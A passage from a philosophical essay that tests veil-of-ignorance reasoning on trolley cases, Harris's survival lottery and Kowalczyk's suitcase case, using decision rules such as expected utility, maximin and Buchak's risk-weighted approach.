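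The dispute over Harsanyi's theorem also makes a practical difference here. The woman who would accept at most a 15% risk has a utility of 0.85 for life without the leg, so by Harsanyi's method she would leave the switch alone, which averages 0.875, against 0.833 for turning the trolley. But if we average well-being instead, and her life without the leg would really go only 72% as well, she should want the trolley turned, because leaving the switch alone then averages only 0.767.

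Each rule has results that are hard to accept. Maximin would forbid killing one person to save a million people's legs. Expected utility would permit killing him to spare enough people a minor injury. If the injury is a thousandth as bad as death, 1,001 people are enough. A defender of expected utility can reply, as in the Chicago example, that people do take small risks of death for small benefits, and that with 1,001 people on the main track, your chance of being the person who dies is 1 in 1,002. The reply is less convincing because the man on the side track did not take that risk himself.

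Rawls's conditions only partly support maximin here. Doing nothing guarantees you at least 0.7, and turning the trolley might leave you far below that, so the case now meets his third condition. But his second condition requires you to care little about keeping your leg, and it is hard to believe that you would.

### How cautious to be

Buchak proposes a rule that falls between expected utility and maximin. You start with the worst outcome an option could have, since you are certain to do at least that well. Then you add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on your chance of getting it. In expected utility, the weight is the probability *p*. A cautious person gives unlikely improvements less weight, such as *p*² in Buchak's example. Maximin is the extreme case, which gives an improvement no weight unless it is certain.

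With *p*² as the weight, the calculation for the five legs is as follows:

- If the bystander turns the trolley, the worst outcome is 0, and you have a 5/6 chance of gaining 1. The value is 0 + (5/6)² × 1 = 0.694.
- If he does nothing, the worst outcome is 0.7, and you have a 1/6 chance of gaining another 0.3. The value is 0.7 + (1/6)² × 0.3 = 0.708.

So this rule narrowly forbids turning the trolley. It lowers the break-even value of life without the leg from 0.8 to about 0.69. A slightly less cautious chooser, who raises the probability to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring it, would want the trolley turned (0.761 against 0.720). In the original Switch, the squared rule gives 0.694 for turning and 0.028 for doing nothing, so caution doesn't change the answer.

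The numbers also mean something different under this rule. If a person who squares probabilities values life without the leg at 0.7, she won't gamble for the leg unless her chance of survival is at least 84%, because 0.84² is about 0.7. An expected utility theorist who watched her choose would assign life without the leg a utility of 0.84, and would attribute her caution to not much minding the loss. Buchak separates how much a person minds an outcome from how she weighs risks. Rawls complained that Harsanyi had mixed the two together.

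Buchak thinks that many attitudes to risk are rational when you choose for yourself, but that when you choose for someone whose attitude you don't know, you should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, an acquaintance's shoulder injury might be equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. You might risk the heat on your own shoulder, but if you don't know how he feels about risk, it seems you should give him the ice. Buchak gives this cautious attitude to everyone behind the veil, and the resulting theory of justice gives more weight to the interests of the worse off, but not all the weight.

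The argument suits a bystander who thinks of himself as the trustee of one of the six. It also explains why he shouldn't be as cautious as maximin requires. Someone who ends up badly off is owed a strong justification, but someone who loses a large benefit is owed one too, even if he is still fairly well off. The argument doesn't specify exactly how cautious the bystander should be. Buchak uses *p*² as an illustration and doesn't claim that it marks the limit of reasonable caution, so she can't be cited as forbidding him to save the five legs. She also keeps Harsanyi's equal chances, and Weithman (2025) points out in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that her defence depends on them.

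Gustafsson argues against extreme caution without assuming anything about your chance of being a particular person. Suppose one social system has an even chance of giving Alice 5 and Bob 1, and an even chance of the reverse, while another gives each of them 2 for certain. If you apply maximin to the final outcomes, you choose the second system, because its worst-off person has 2 instead of 1. But Alice and Bob can each expect 3 on average under the first system, so your prospects are better there whoever you turn out to be. Choosing the second therefore violates *ex ante* Pareto, the principle that we shouldn't choose an option if another available one gives everyone better prospects.

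The argument works even if the parties are somewhat averse to risk, as long as they aren't extremely averse to it. It also requires that each actual person's prospects improve, and in Switch the workman's don't. So it gives us a reason to distrust maximin as a rule for choosing behind the veil, but it can't show that turning the trolley is in everybody's interest.

Defenders of Rawls have replied. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, say the examples assume that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group, which begs the question in favour of utilitarianism. *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2021) calls the examples contrived and denies that they show what the parties would choose. The first reply seems more serious, but Gustafsson could answer that he is only asking what each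 party would want for herself, as Rawls's own method requires.

Nebel finds a related problem for Buchak's middle position. The weights in the example below are equivalent to squaring the probabilities. Cat and Dan face a choice between two policies, and what they get depends on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Value to Cat | Value to Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy E | Cat 10, Dan 20 | Cat 50, Dan 20 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
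| Policy F | Cat 46, Dan 10 | Cat 10, Dan 46 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Cat and Dan are both cautious, and both prefer E. E gives Cat 10 for certain and a 1/2 chance of 40 more, which is worth 10 + (1/2)² × 40 = 20 to her. But someone behind the veil doesn't know whether she is Cat or Dan, or how the coin will land. She sees four equally likely results for each policy, and with the same degree of caution she prefers F. So she chooses a policy that both Cat and Dan would reject, even though she knows she is one of them.

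The veiled chooser can also make the opposite mistake. A third policy gives Cat and Dan 20 each on heads, and gives Cat 50 and Dan 10 on tails. By Buchak's standard for distributions, its result is better than F's however the coin lands, but behind the veil it is also worth only 17.5. Nebel objects to using the veil to derive Buchak's theory of distribution from her theory of rational choice, but doesn't claim to have refuted either theory. Expected utility avoids the problem because it gives the same value whether you average over people first or over the coin first.

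The case of the five legs involves no coin, so a cautious chooser can still want the bystander to leave the switch alone without facing this conflict. She has to explain why she weighs risks as she does, and someone who prefers expected utility has to defend the value they put on a leg. Neither has to do this in Switch, because everyone stands to lose the same thing. Any rule that ranks a larger chance of living above a smaller one supports turning the trolley. Leximin gives the same result without using chances, and even plain maximin gives no reason against turning it.

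## The same calculation on the footbridge and in the hospital

Behind the veil, the case for turning the trolley in Switch supports pushing the man in Footbridge just as strongly. If you are equally likely to be any of the six people involved, the five workmen and the man at the railing, you have a 5/6 chance of surviving if the bystander pushes and a 1/6 chance if he doesn't. The chances are the same in Transplant, where the six are the five patients and the young man who came in for a check-up. If you care only about staying alive, you will want the bystander to push and the surgeon to operate.

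Changing the decision rule doesn't help distinguish the three cases. Leximin compares one death with five in all of them, and Buchak's cautious rule favours acting just as strongly whether the agent uses a switch, his hands or a scalpel. Any rule based only on who lives, who dies and how likely each result is will treat the cases the same way.

So the veil, used this way, can't explain why most people accept Switch but reject the footbridge and hospital cases. Anyone convinced by the argument in Switch must either accept it in the hospital too or say what it leaves out.

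### The survival lottery

In 1975 the philosopher John Harris argued in *The Survival Lottery* that we should take the hospital result seriously. He imagined two dying patients, Y, who needs a heart, and Z, who needs lungs. With no spare organs, doctors could save both only by killing a healthy person, A. The doctors refuse because A is innocent. Y and Z reply that they are just as innocent, and that a rule that protects A while they die simply favors the lucky over the unlucky.

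Letting doctors haul passers-by off the street would cause terror and give doctors far too much power, so Harris has Y and Z propose a lottery. Everyone gets a number. Whenever doctors have two or more patients whom transplants could save, and no organs from natural deaths, a computer picks a suitable donor at random, who is killed so that the patients can live. Patients who ruined their own organs by smoking or drinking don't qualify for help.

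Suppose 500 people in a city of a million die each year because they can't get an organ, and each donor could save five. The lottery would kill 100 people a year and save the 500, so your yearly risk of dying, either as a donor or for lack of an organ, would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. If each donor could save only two, 250 donors would die and your risk would be 1 in 4,000. Harris doesn't mention a veil, but the reason for joining is much the same as it would be behind one, since you don't know whether you will need a heart or have to give one up.

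One objection to the lottery is that people might live in dread of being chosen. Harris replies that the risk could be smaller than that of dying on the roads, which most of us don't dread. He finds the objection from self-defence more promising. If I may kill A to save Y and Z, someone else may kill me to save P and Q, and many people feel that nobody should have to give up his life for others. But Harris finds it paradoxical to reject the lottery for this reason, since it would give each person a better chance of a long life.

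Another objection is that the doctors could spare healthy people by using one dying patient's organs to save others. This would work in Transplant, where two patients need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. If the heart patient's other organs are sound, the surgeon could kill him instead of the young man and save the other four. Behind the veil, your chance of surviving would be 5/6 either way, so you have no reason to prefer one option. Most people would surely think it less bad to kill the patient, who will otherwise die today. Y and Z disagree, because they say that choosing donors only from the sick treats sick people's lives as worth less, and that under the lottery the sick are no longer going to die anyway.

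Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, sides with Harris on killing and letting die. He suggests making the scheme voluntary, as a kind of mutual benefit society, so that nobody chosen could complain of unfairness. But he objects that the lottery would reward imprudence. A glutton who strains his heart could get a new one from somebody who eats sensibly. People in poor health might escape the draw, because their organs would be of little use. Excluding smokers and drinkers, as Harris does, doesn't solve this, since sugar, eggs, stressful jobs and careless driving also contribute to organ failure. Singer concludes that the scheme would either make the whole community less healthy or require rules about almost everything its members do.

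How serious this is depends on how many people each donor can save. If each donor saves five, organ failures would have to rise fivefold, from 500 to 2,500 a year, before the lottery killed as many people as the shortage had. If each saves two, organ failures would only have to double. A doubling over a few generations of carefree eating is easier to imagine than a fivefold increase, so Singer's objection is stronger against Harris's lottery, in which each donor saves two, than against one in which each donor saves five.

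The objection also applies only to a standing policy, not to a surgeon who operates once and tells nobody. But the lottery does little to justify that surgeon, because its members run a risk and get something in return. The young man in Transplant never joined a lottery and wasn't picked by a draw. The surgeon picked him because he had the right blood type and happened to come in that day.

### Distrusting the verdict on Footbridge

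Joshua Greene defends the result differently, by questioning our reluctance to push. In experiments he ran with colleagues, people objected more to pushing the man by hand than to dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. Greene thinks it obvious that the use of muscle makes no moral difference. If our judgement responds to something irrelevant, we shouldn't trust it as evidence that pushing is wrong. *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (Greene, Huang and Bazerman, 2022) also argues that its experiments with the veil support consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its outcomes.

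Greene's argument weakens one piece of evidence, but it doesn't apply to every case. Thomson thought that wobbling a low handrail so that the man falls off the bridge is just as wrong as pushing him. She also discusses a case of Foot's in which doctors can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom they can't move. Thomson thought that the doctors surely may not go ahead even though nobody touches the sixth patient, so a dislike of physical force can't be the reason for that judgement.

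In a discussion note in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2025), Ian Stoner and Jason Swartwood defend using Transplant as a counterexample to the belief that we may kill one person to save many. They add that such a judgement must withstand scrutiny before it counts. Greene has supplied some of that scrutiny, but the veil can't add to it, because its calculation ignores how people die and so gives the same answer whether or not that matters.

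### What the calculation leaves out

Foot, Thomson and Kamm all hold that it matters how a death comes about, but they disagree about what makes the difference. Foot pointed to the distinction between injuring people and failing to help them. Another familiar idea is that the surgeon uses the young man, while the bystander in Switch doesn't use the workman. Under Thomson's test for this, an agent uses the one to save the five only if he could not have saved the five had the one vanished just before he acted. The surgeon would have no organs if the young man vanished, but the bystander could still turn the trolley onto an empty track if the workman did.

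Thomson didn't think that this distinction solved the problem, partly because of a case now known as Loop. In this case, the side track curves round and rejoins the main track. If the one large workman didn't stop the trolley, it would come back and hit the five from the other side, so turning it saves them only because it hits him. Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made a major moral difference, and concluded that the bystander may still turn the trolley.

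| Case | Does the rescue need the one person? | Does the agent redirect the threat to the five? | Thomson's view in 1985 | Your chance of surviving if the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | Yes | Permitted | 5/6 |
| Loop | Yes | Yes | Permitted | 5/6 |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | Forbidden | 5/6 |
| Transplant | Yes | No | Forbidden | 5/6 |
| Hospital gas | No | No | Forbidden | 5/6 |

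Neither of the middle columns matches Thomson's verdicts by itself, which is why she added that the agent must not redirect the threat by infringing the one person's rights. Kamm looks for the answer in the causal structure of the acts. But the odds of survival in the last column are the same in every case, so someone who considers only those odds cannot tell who is right about the other columns.

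The odds also leave out what people have done. Thomson imagines that the five on the track are gangsters disguised as workmen, who have tied an innocent man to the side track, hoping you will turn the trolley onto him. She thinks this could make it better for the trolley to hit the five. Behind the veil, you are still five times as likely to be one of the gangsters as to be the innocent man, so you would want the trolley turned.

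Baumann (2020), in *Trolleys, Transplants and Inequality*, objects to the veil's assumption that the people in the case could have traded places. In Switch they could have, since swapping the lone workman with one of the five changes nothing relevant. But in Transplant the young man is healthy and the patients are ill wherever they are, so he can't be one of them. Baumann also compares people's situations before and after the choice. In Switch, one side stays as it was and the other loses. In Transplant, the patients can gain, while the young man can at best stay as he is.

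Baumann's principle permits harming the smaller number when roles are exchangeable and the possible gains and losses are equal, and forbids it when neither condition holds. Footbridge seems to fall in between. The roles are not exchangeable, since the five workmen are presumably too light to stop a trolley, but the gains and losses are the same as in Switch. A defender of the veil would reply that health is the kind of luck it should hide. Rawls's parties don't know their own natural assets, and Y and Z would hardly accept that they must die because their illness prevents them from swapping roles. Baumann has found a real difference between the cases, but it is hard to see why it should count against the sick.

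Intention also makes no difference to the odds. According to Harris's *Hanink on the Survival Lottery* (1978), J. G. Hanink objected that Y and Z can't have A killed without intending his death, whereas a doctor can fail to save them without intending theirs. Harris had already given Y and Z a reply in 1975. They could say that they don't want A to die and only want a couple of his organs, and that they would be delighted if artificial ones worked as well. But this reply would excuse almost anyone. The bystander who pushes the man off the bridge could equally say that he only wanted something heavy on the track.

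### The price of being used

You can try to put some of this back into the calculation. Nothing about the veil requires you to care only about survival, and perhaps you also mind how you die. Let being left to die be a loss of 1, and let being killed as a means of saving others be a loss of *m*. In Footbridge, your expected losses are:

- *m*/6 if the bystander pushes the man
- 5/6 if the bystander does nothing

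You would reject pushing only if *m* is greater than 5. If being killed as a means is twice as bad as being left to die, your expected loss is 0.33 if the bystander pushes and 0.83 if he doesn't, so you still want him to push. If it is six times as bad, the loss from pushing rises to 1, and you don't. The same figures apply in Transplant. In Switch the workman dies as a side effect, so if we leave his loss at 1, you still want the trolley turned. A value of *m* above 5 therefore gives the common verdict in all three cases.

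Suppose being killed by a trolley counts as a loss of 1, and being pushed under one to save other people counts as a loss of *m*. You can choose between two fates. In the first, a trolley is certain to kill you and nobody intervenes. In the second, you have a four in five chance of a full life and a one in five chance that somebody will push you under a trolley to save other people. The expected loss is 1 in the first and *m*/5 in the second, so you would prefer certain death if *m* is greater than 5.

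It is hard to find anything in your own interests that would justify this. The man on the bridge has a few seconds of terror, but so do workmen who see a trolley coming. The young man could die under anaesthetic, while the patients die of organ failure. People can care about how they die for reasons other than pain. Someone might dread murder more than illness and sensibly accept a somewhat higher risk of illness to avoid it, but accepting five times the risk is much harder to justify.

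The value of *m* also has to rise with the number of people on the track. With 100 people in danger, *m* must be more than 100, and with a million, more than a million. If you think pushing is wrong however many lives it would save, no finite value is large enough, and you would have to prefer certain death to the slightest risk of being used.

Giving so much weight to being used is harder still to defend if, like Thomson, you think that even a harmless shove infringes the man's rights. If being used is a separate loss, added to the loss of death, it must be worse than four deaths to rule out pushing in Footbridge. Now imagine that a shove would stop a trolley heading for four people, and that the man would land unhurt. With that weighting, you would want the bystander to let the four die. You could avoid this by saying that being used is terrible only when it kills you, but then you need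 to explain why being used and killed is so much worse than the two losses added together.

Even someone who accepted that drawback wouldn't reach Thomson's verdicts in the other cases. They would forbid turning the trolley in Loop, where the rescue depends on the workman's presence, and allow the doctors to make the gas, since the sixth patient's presence does nothing to help the five.

A deeper difficulty is that counting some deaths as worse because of how they happen gives you a reason to want fewer of them. A deontic constraint, such as a prohibition on killing one person to save others, can forbid a killing even when it would prevent several more. In one version of Transplant, the surgeon poisoned the five patients to inherit their money and now regrets it. If he lets them die, he will have murdered five people, and if he operates, he will have killed one. Thomson thought that he still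 must not operate. But if the young man's death is so bad because someone takes his life for a purpose of their own, the patients' deaths are just as bad. You are then comparing *m*/6 with 5*m*/6, and you would want the surgeon to operate however large *m* is.

Finally, being used may seem so bad because it wrongs you. That would explain giving it so much weight, but it raises the same problem as the bystander's guilt, because you would have to know that pushing wrongs the man before you could calculate whether the bystander may push him.

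### Rawls on single rescues

Rawls did not intend his veil for any of these cases. He says we have no reason to assume in advance that principles suited to a society's basic institutions will hold everywhere else. He specifically excludes the case of someone deciding how to allocate goods to needy people they know, which is close to the position of a surgeon with five patients and one possible donor.

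Rawls's ranking of liberty above economic gain doesn't settle the surgeon's case. His first principle gives everyone equal basic liberties, including freedom of the person. It takes priority over the second, which governs inequalities of wealth and position, so no increase in prosperity can make up for a loss of basic liberty. But the five patients need the organs to stay alive, and the priority rule doesn't cover how to rank one person's liberty against five people's lives.

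Rawls's argument about keeping agreements is more relevant to the survival lottery. The parties in the original position choose once and for all, so they shouldn't accept terms that they couldn't honour if things went badly for them. Someone who agrees to the lottery has to accept being killed if her number is drawn, and probably few people could promise this in good faith. But Rawls also says that the objection would not apply if all the options carried similar risks. Y could claim that they do, since without a lottery he has to accept his own death even though one of the many healthy hearts in his city could save him.

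Rawls's account of treating people as means does not condemn the lottery either. In his view, a society treats people as means when it is prepared to give them lower prospects in life so that others can have higher ones. If everyone faces the same risks, the lottery raises everyone's prospects, including those of the people it will later kill. Someone who feels that the lottery plainly uses the donors must have a different idea in mind, closer to Thomson's test, which concerns what the agent needs from a particular person at the time.

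Rawls did think that his parties would adopt some principles for individuals, including a duty not to injure anyone and a duty to help people in danger if we can do so without too much risk or loss to ourselves. Like Foot, he found it plausible that negative duties weigh more than positive ones, but he didn't pursue the point. He saw no obvious rules for conflicts between duties and admitted that he didn't know how to settle them. He rejected the principle of utility as a general answer, though he allowed that it might have a place in limited contexts outside institutions. That restriction could count against the surgeon, who holds a position in a hospital, but it can't separate Switch from Footbridge, because the person deciding in both cases is a passer-by.

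## What the chooser still knows

The calculation for Footbridge assumed that you are as likely to be the man at the railing as any one of the five workmen. But only a very heavy person can stop the trolley, and most people know roughly what they weigh. If you still know your weight behind the veil, you can tell which position you are more likely to occupy and choose in your own favor. You may also keep your religion or your dislike of gambling, and either can change your answer without your noticing.

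### Heavy and light

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 are heavy enough to stop a trolley. One day a trolley will threaten five random townspeople while one random heavy person stands on a bridge over the track. The townspeople meet beforehand to decide whether a bystander should push the heavy person onto the track.

A heavy person has a 1% chance of being the one on the bridge and about a 0.5% chance of being on the track. If the bystander is willing to push, the heavy person would die on the bridge but be saved on the track, so her risk of dying doubles from about 0.5% to 1%. A light person's risk would fall from about 0.5% to zero, because he would also be saved on the track and his body is too light to stop the trolley, so there would be no reason to push him.

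| What you know | Your chance of being pushed | Your chance of being saved | What you want |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are heavy | 1% | 0.5% | No pushing |
| You are light | 0 | 0.5% | Pushing |
| You don't know your weight | 0.1% | 0.5% | Pushing |

Your weight can affect your choice even if you are unsure of it. If you think you have an even chance of being heavy, your risk of being pushed is 0.5%, which is just enough to cancel your chance of being saved. If you think you are probably heavy, you will refuse.

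Whether heavy people refuse also depends on how rare they are. If there were 200 of them, each would have a 0.5% chance of being on the bridge and would neither gain nor lose from pushing. If there were 300, they would favor pushing, like everybody else. With five people on the track, heavy people gain from pushing only if they make up more than a fifth of the town. If there were only 100 of them, they would gain only with more than ten people on the track.

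In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) based a new explanation of the trolley cases on who gains in advance. She supposed that the six people on the tracks are workmen and that the trolley company draws lots each morning to decide where they work. Before the draw, every workman has a better chance of surviving a runaway trolley if the bystander will turn it. She thought turning it is permissible for this reason. But she then imagined a class of workmen called Beam Fitters, who always work alone, while everyone else goes out in groups of five. Beam Fitters would have good reason to object, because turning the trolley could kill them but never save them. Heavy people in the town have some chance of being on the track, so they would accept the risk of being killed if enough lives could be saved, but a Beam Fitter who cares only about his own survival would not accept it for any number of lives.

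Thomson dealt with Transplant in the same way. Healthy adults mostly know that they are healthy, and the surgeon would be cutting up healthy people. Organ failure also isn't random, since the way people live affects their health. Those who have given up steak, gin and cigarettes might well resent dying for those who haven't. She concluded that there is no time when everyone would agree to the operation, whereas all the workmen would agree to turning the trolley if asked before the draw. But she thought the surgeon may operate in an imaginary world where organs fail unpredictably, whatever people do, and nobody minds being cut up for others.

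Thomson lets people keep what they know about themselves. Someone who prefers the veil can hide weight and health, just as Rawls hid wealth from the man thinking about taxes. It would be odd to make a rich man forget his money and let a heavy man use his weight. But the rich man wants to keep an advantage, while the heavy man wants to avoid a danger that his neighbours don't face. If the townspeople ignore their weight, they will choose pushing, since it offers each of them a 0.5% chance of rescue for a 0.1% risk. That may be the impartial choice. But the heavy people know that pushing doesn't improve their chances, and it would be false to tell them it does.

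Sometimes changing the rule is easier than thickening the veil. The company could make the Beam Fitters take turns in the larger groups, so that their odds match everyone else's. The town can't share out weight, but it could offer heavy people a package that covers switches as well as the bridge. Suppose that for every emergency at the bridge there are two at a switch, each with six random townspeople on the tracks. In each switch emergency, turning the trolley gives everyone a 0.5% chance of being saved and a 0.1% chance of being killed. Over the two, a heavy person's chance of survival rises by 0.8 percentage points, more than the 0.5 she loses at the bridge, so she would prefer a rule of always saving the greater number to no rule. But she would like a rule that covers only the switches even more, and once someone proposes it, the package no longer has everybody's support.

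### Beliefs and attitudes to risk

People with equal odds can still disagree because they value different things. Thomson asked whether some of the workmen might believe that the course of a runaway trolley should be left to chance, Fate or God. She found it hard to imagine anyone believing this without believing the same about appendicitis. But she thought that the more firmly the workmen held such a view, and the more central it was to their lives, the stronger the case for the bystander to leave the switch alone.

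The belief would have to be very strong to change the choice. Let death be worth 0, surviving by chance 1, and surviving because somebody interfered *w*. If all six workmen share the belief, turning the trolley is worth 5*w*/6 to each of them and leaving it is worth 1/6, so they would want the bystander to do nothing only if *w* is less than 0.2. If only one of the six holds the belief, and you might be any of them, you would want the trolley turned even if he sets no value on being rescued, because turning it is worth 25/36, or 0.69, and leaving it is worth 0.17.

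That last calculation uses the believer's own view of being rescued, as Harsanyi's method requires. His chooser compares being one person in one situation with being another person in another situation, taking on each person's tastes and beliefs. Economists call these comparisons extended preferences. Wanting to keep your leg is an ordinary preference, but preferring to be a pianist who has lost a leg rather than a dancer who has lost one is an extended preference.

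Extended preferences are meant to replace the chooser's attitudes with those of the people affected. In the case of five legs against one life, suppose three of the six people would accept at most a 10% risk of death to save a leg, and the other three would accept up to 30%. The first three therefore value life without the leg at 0.9, and the others value it at 0.7. If each uses only her own figure, the first three want to leave the switch alone, and the others want to turn it. If each considers that she might be any of the six, she uses the average, 0.8, which is the break-even point, so all six are indifferent between the two options.

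Even if you know how the dancer ranks everything that could happen to a dancer, and how the pianist ranks everything that could happen to a pianist, you can't tell from these rankings whose life is better. To compare their lives you need a further standard, and it may be your own, which is why Mongin's banker and shoemaker disagreed.

Taking people as they are can also mean counting their malicious preferences. If one of the six despises labourers and would be glad to see them die, his pleasure is included in the average. Harsanyi later excluded malicious preferences, which seems sensible, but doing so is a moral judgement that does not come from the veil.

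Rawls hid people's values instead. He also hid any special attitude to risk and any tendency to optimism or pessimism, so that gamblers couldn't press for rules that suit them. But nobody can choose between risks without some attitude to risk. If the parties may not use their own, whoever designs the thought experiment has to give them one, as Buchak does. The assigned attitude does no harm in Switch, but it can decide the answer in the case of the five legs.

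Hiding a conviction from the chooser can also mean ignoring something that ought to count. Thomson describes David, who is unconscious with his leg crushed under a tree and will live only if a doctor cuts the leg off. Normally the doctor may do it, but Thomson thinks not if David is a deeply committed Christian Scientist. A mere flirtation with Christian Science would not be enough to rule out operating while he is unconscious. A doctor who asked what he would want in David's place if he didn't know his own religion would presumably amputate every time.

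The workman who wants to leave things to God is in a different position, because following his wishes would also determine what happens to five other people. It seems reasonable to respect a person's convictions about his own treatment but to set them aside when they would decide whether others live.

### An ear in the suitcase

So far the ignorance has been partly or wholly imaginary. In other cases the people involved really don't know who is where, and the difficulty is that somebody may find out. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, describes three people, Aye, Bea and Cee, each trapped in a suitcase. Two suitcases are on a railway track in front of a trolley and the third is on a footbridge. Someone has just shuffled them, so nobody knows who is where. Pulling a lever would topple the suitcase on the bridge onto the track and stop the trolley, cutting each person's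 risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. In a second version, everybody knows who is on the bridge.

Kowalczyk's case is a smaller version of one by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Hare's *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) argues that you should do what is best in expectation for everybody. According to Kowalczyk, Hare thinks you must topple the suitcase if you don't know who is in it, but may topple it or leave it if you do. Hare thinks biographical knowledge makes the difference because knowing the lives at stake in all their detail makes your reasons for and against acting incomparable. Neither set of reasons is stronger, and they aren't equally strong either.

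Biographical knowledge, however, comes in degrees. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post, quotes a scene from Hare's paper in which you notice the occupant's "red, fleshy ear" sticking out of a crack in the suitcase. The post then asks what would follow if you saw an outline or the left side of the head, or learned the person's height and childhood name. It argues that there is no principled point at which you have learned enough to know who is on the bridge.

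If all that matters is whether everyone's chances improve, there is such a point. Suppose there are six suitcases, five of them on the track. The ear has an earring, and you know which of the six people wear one.

- If three of them do, each of the three has a 1/3 chance of being on the bridge. Toppling the suitcase cuts their risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and the other three go from certain death to certain survival.
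- If two of them do, each of the two has an even chance of dying whether you act or not, so they gain nothing.
- If only one does, you know who she is, and she is certain to lose.

Acting improves a person's chances of survival if she is less than 50% likely to be the one on the bridge. A clue about who is on the bridge therefore matters only if it raises someone's probability of being there to at least 50%. Seeing the sweat on that person's ear changes nothing if the ear could be anyone's.

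This answer won't satisfy Hare, who cares about what you know about people's lives, not just their odds. It is also awkwardly sensitive to small differences in those odds. If someone has a 49% chance of being on the bridge, toppling the suitcase raises her chance of survival by two percentage points, but if she has a 51% chance, toppling it lowers her chance of survival by two points. Her prospects are nearly the same in both cases, but in the second you can no longer say that everyone gains.

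Setiya (2020), in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, agrees that not knowing who will die affects the ethics of killing, but he ties this to personal acquaintance. He doesn't think biographical knowledge can explain it. In a passage that Kowalczyk quotes, he says it would not matter if the people were perfect duplicates of one another who lead identical, solitary lives, or if you had only just met them and knew nothing about them. If you can see a stranger on the bridge and two more on the track, you know no more about their lives than you did when they were in suitcases, yet most people who object to pushing would object here too.

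The example seems to refute the idea that you need to know someone's life story before it is wrong to push him. But it also leaves Setiya's own view vague, since it isn't obvious that seeing only a person's ear makes you acquainted with him. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* uses six identical twins to raise the opposite worry. If you may push a twin you can't see, and seeing him tells you nothing new, it seems you may also push him when you can see him. But it would be strange if whether you may kill a man depended on whether he looks like the other five.

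One remedy is to avoid looking at the ear. You don't need to do this if you are only imagining the veil, because you can disregard what you see. But if your permission to act depends on real ignorance, you have a reason to stay ignorant. Kowalczyk imagines that you know who is where but could take a pill to forget. Aye, Bea and Cee don't know their own places, and they know that you will topple the suitcase only if you have forgotten who is in it. If they care about their own survival, they will beg you to take the pill. Kowalczyk finds it hard to believe that morality could recommend this, and it does seem strange that you should have to damage your memory before you may help people.

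### The person on the bridge

Even a useless clue gives you a new way of referring to somebody. If you topple the suitcase, "the person with that ear" is certain to die, while Aye, who may be the same person, has only a 1/3 chance of dying.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani turned this into a general objection to the claim that an act improves everyone's prospects. In *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017), she argues that a person's prospects can depend on which description we use to identify them. Until we specify the descriptions, "better for everyone" can give inconsistent results.

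She develops the point in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* with the example of a doctor, Penelope, who has one dose of medicine for two patients. Penelope knows that the patients are called Alice and Belinda, and that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is on her way, but she doesn't know which of them is Alice. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose is worth 4, and no dose is worth 0. If Penelope gives the full dose to Ms Smith, Alice and Belinda can each expect 5, which is better for both than the 4 they would get from splitting it. But from the same information, Penelope can also work out that Ms Smith would get 10 and Ms Jones 0, so splitting the dose would be better for Ms Jones.

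The suitcases work in the same way.

| How you pick the person out | Risk of death if you topple the suitcase | Risk of death if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| Aye | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bea | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Cee | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The person on the bridge | 1 | 0 |
| The nearer person on the track | 0 | 1 |
| The farther person on the track | 0 | 1 |

Everyone gains if you identify people by name, but if you identify them by place, two gain and one is sure to lose. You can also identify people by place in Switch, for example as "the workman on the side track".

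*Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* rejects repairing the principle by insisting that one set of descriptions is the right one to use. Deciding which descriptions matter is itself a moral choice, and the principle was appealing because it seemed to require only a concern for each person. The article then considers two other ways to repair the principle.

On the more permissive repair, an act is better for everyone if there is at least one set of descriptions under which everyone gains. This condition is much too easy to satisfy. Suppose the suitcases are open and you can see that Aye is on the bridge. Someone has rolled a die where you can't see it, and you make up three names. "Xan" is Aye if the die shows 1 or 2, Bea if it shows 3 or 4, and Cee if it shows 5 or 6. "Yul" is Bea, Cee or Aye on the same rolls, and "Zed" is Cee, Aye or Bea. Whatever the die shows, each of the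 three people has exactly one of the new names. Xan, Yul and Zed each have a 1/3 chance of being Aye, so each has a 1/3 risk of death if you push and a 2/3 risk if you don't. Pushing Aye therefore counts as better for everyone, only because you made up new names.

The article concludes that, on the permissive reading, the principle nearly always amounts to utilitarianism, because you can use the trick whenever one option has the higher total. It also notes the resemblance to Harsanyi's argument. When you work out Xan's prospects, you take the point of view of someone who doesn't know which of the three people she is.

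The stricter repair, which the article prefers, requires that everyone gain under every admissible set of descriptions. Toppling the suitcase fails this test even when nobody knows who is in it, because "the person on the bridge" loses. But some attractive lotteries fail it too. If Penelope tossed a coin to decide who gets the full dose, Alice and Belinda could each expect 5 instead of 4, but "the patient who loses the toss" would do better if Penelope split the dose. Both patients can prefer the toss while knowing that one of them will lose it, and it is hard to see why that should prevent us from saying that both have better prospects.

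"The person on the bridge" refers to somebody just as real as Aye, even though it is a description and not a name. Suppose the person in the suitcase on the bridge tells you about their childhood, marriage and hopes, but not their name. You would soon know a great deal about them, and "Aye" would be only a label that might or might not be theirs. It would then seem arbitrary to work out Aye's prospects and ignore those of the person talking to you.

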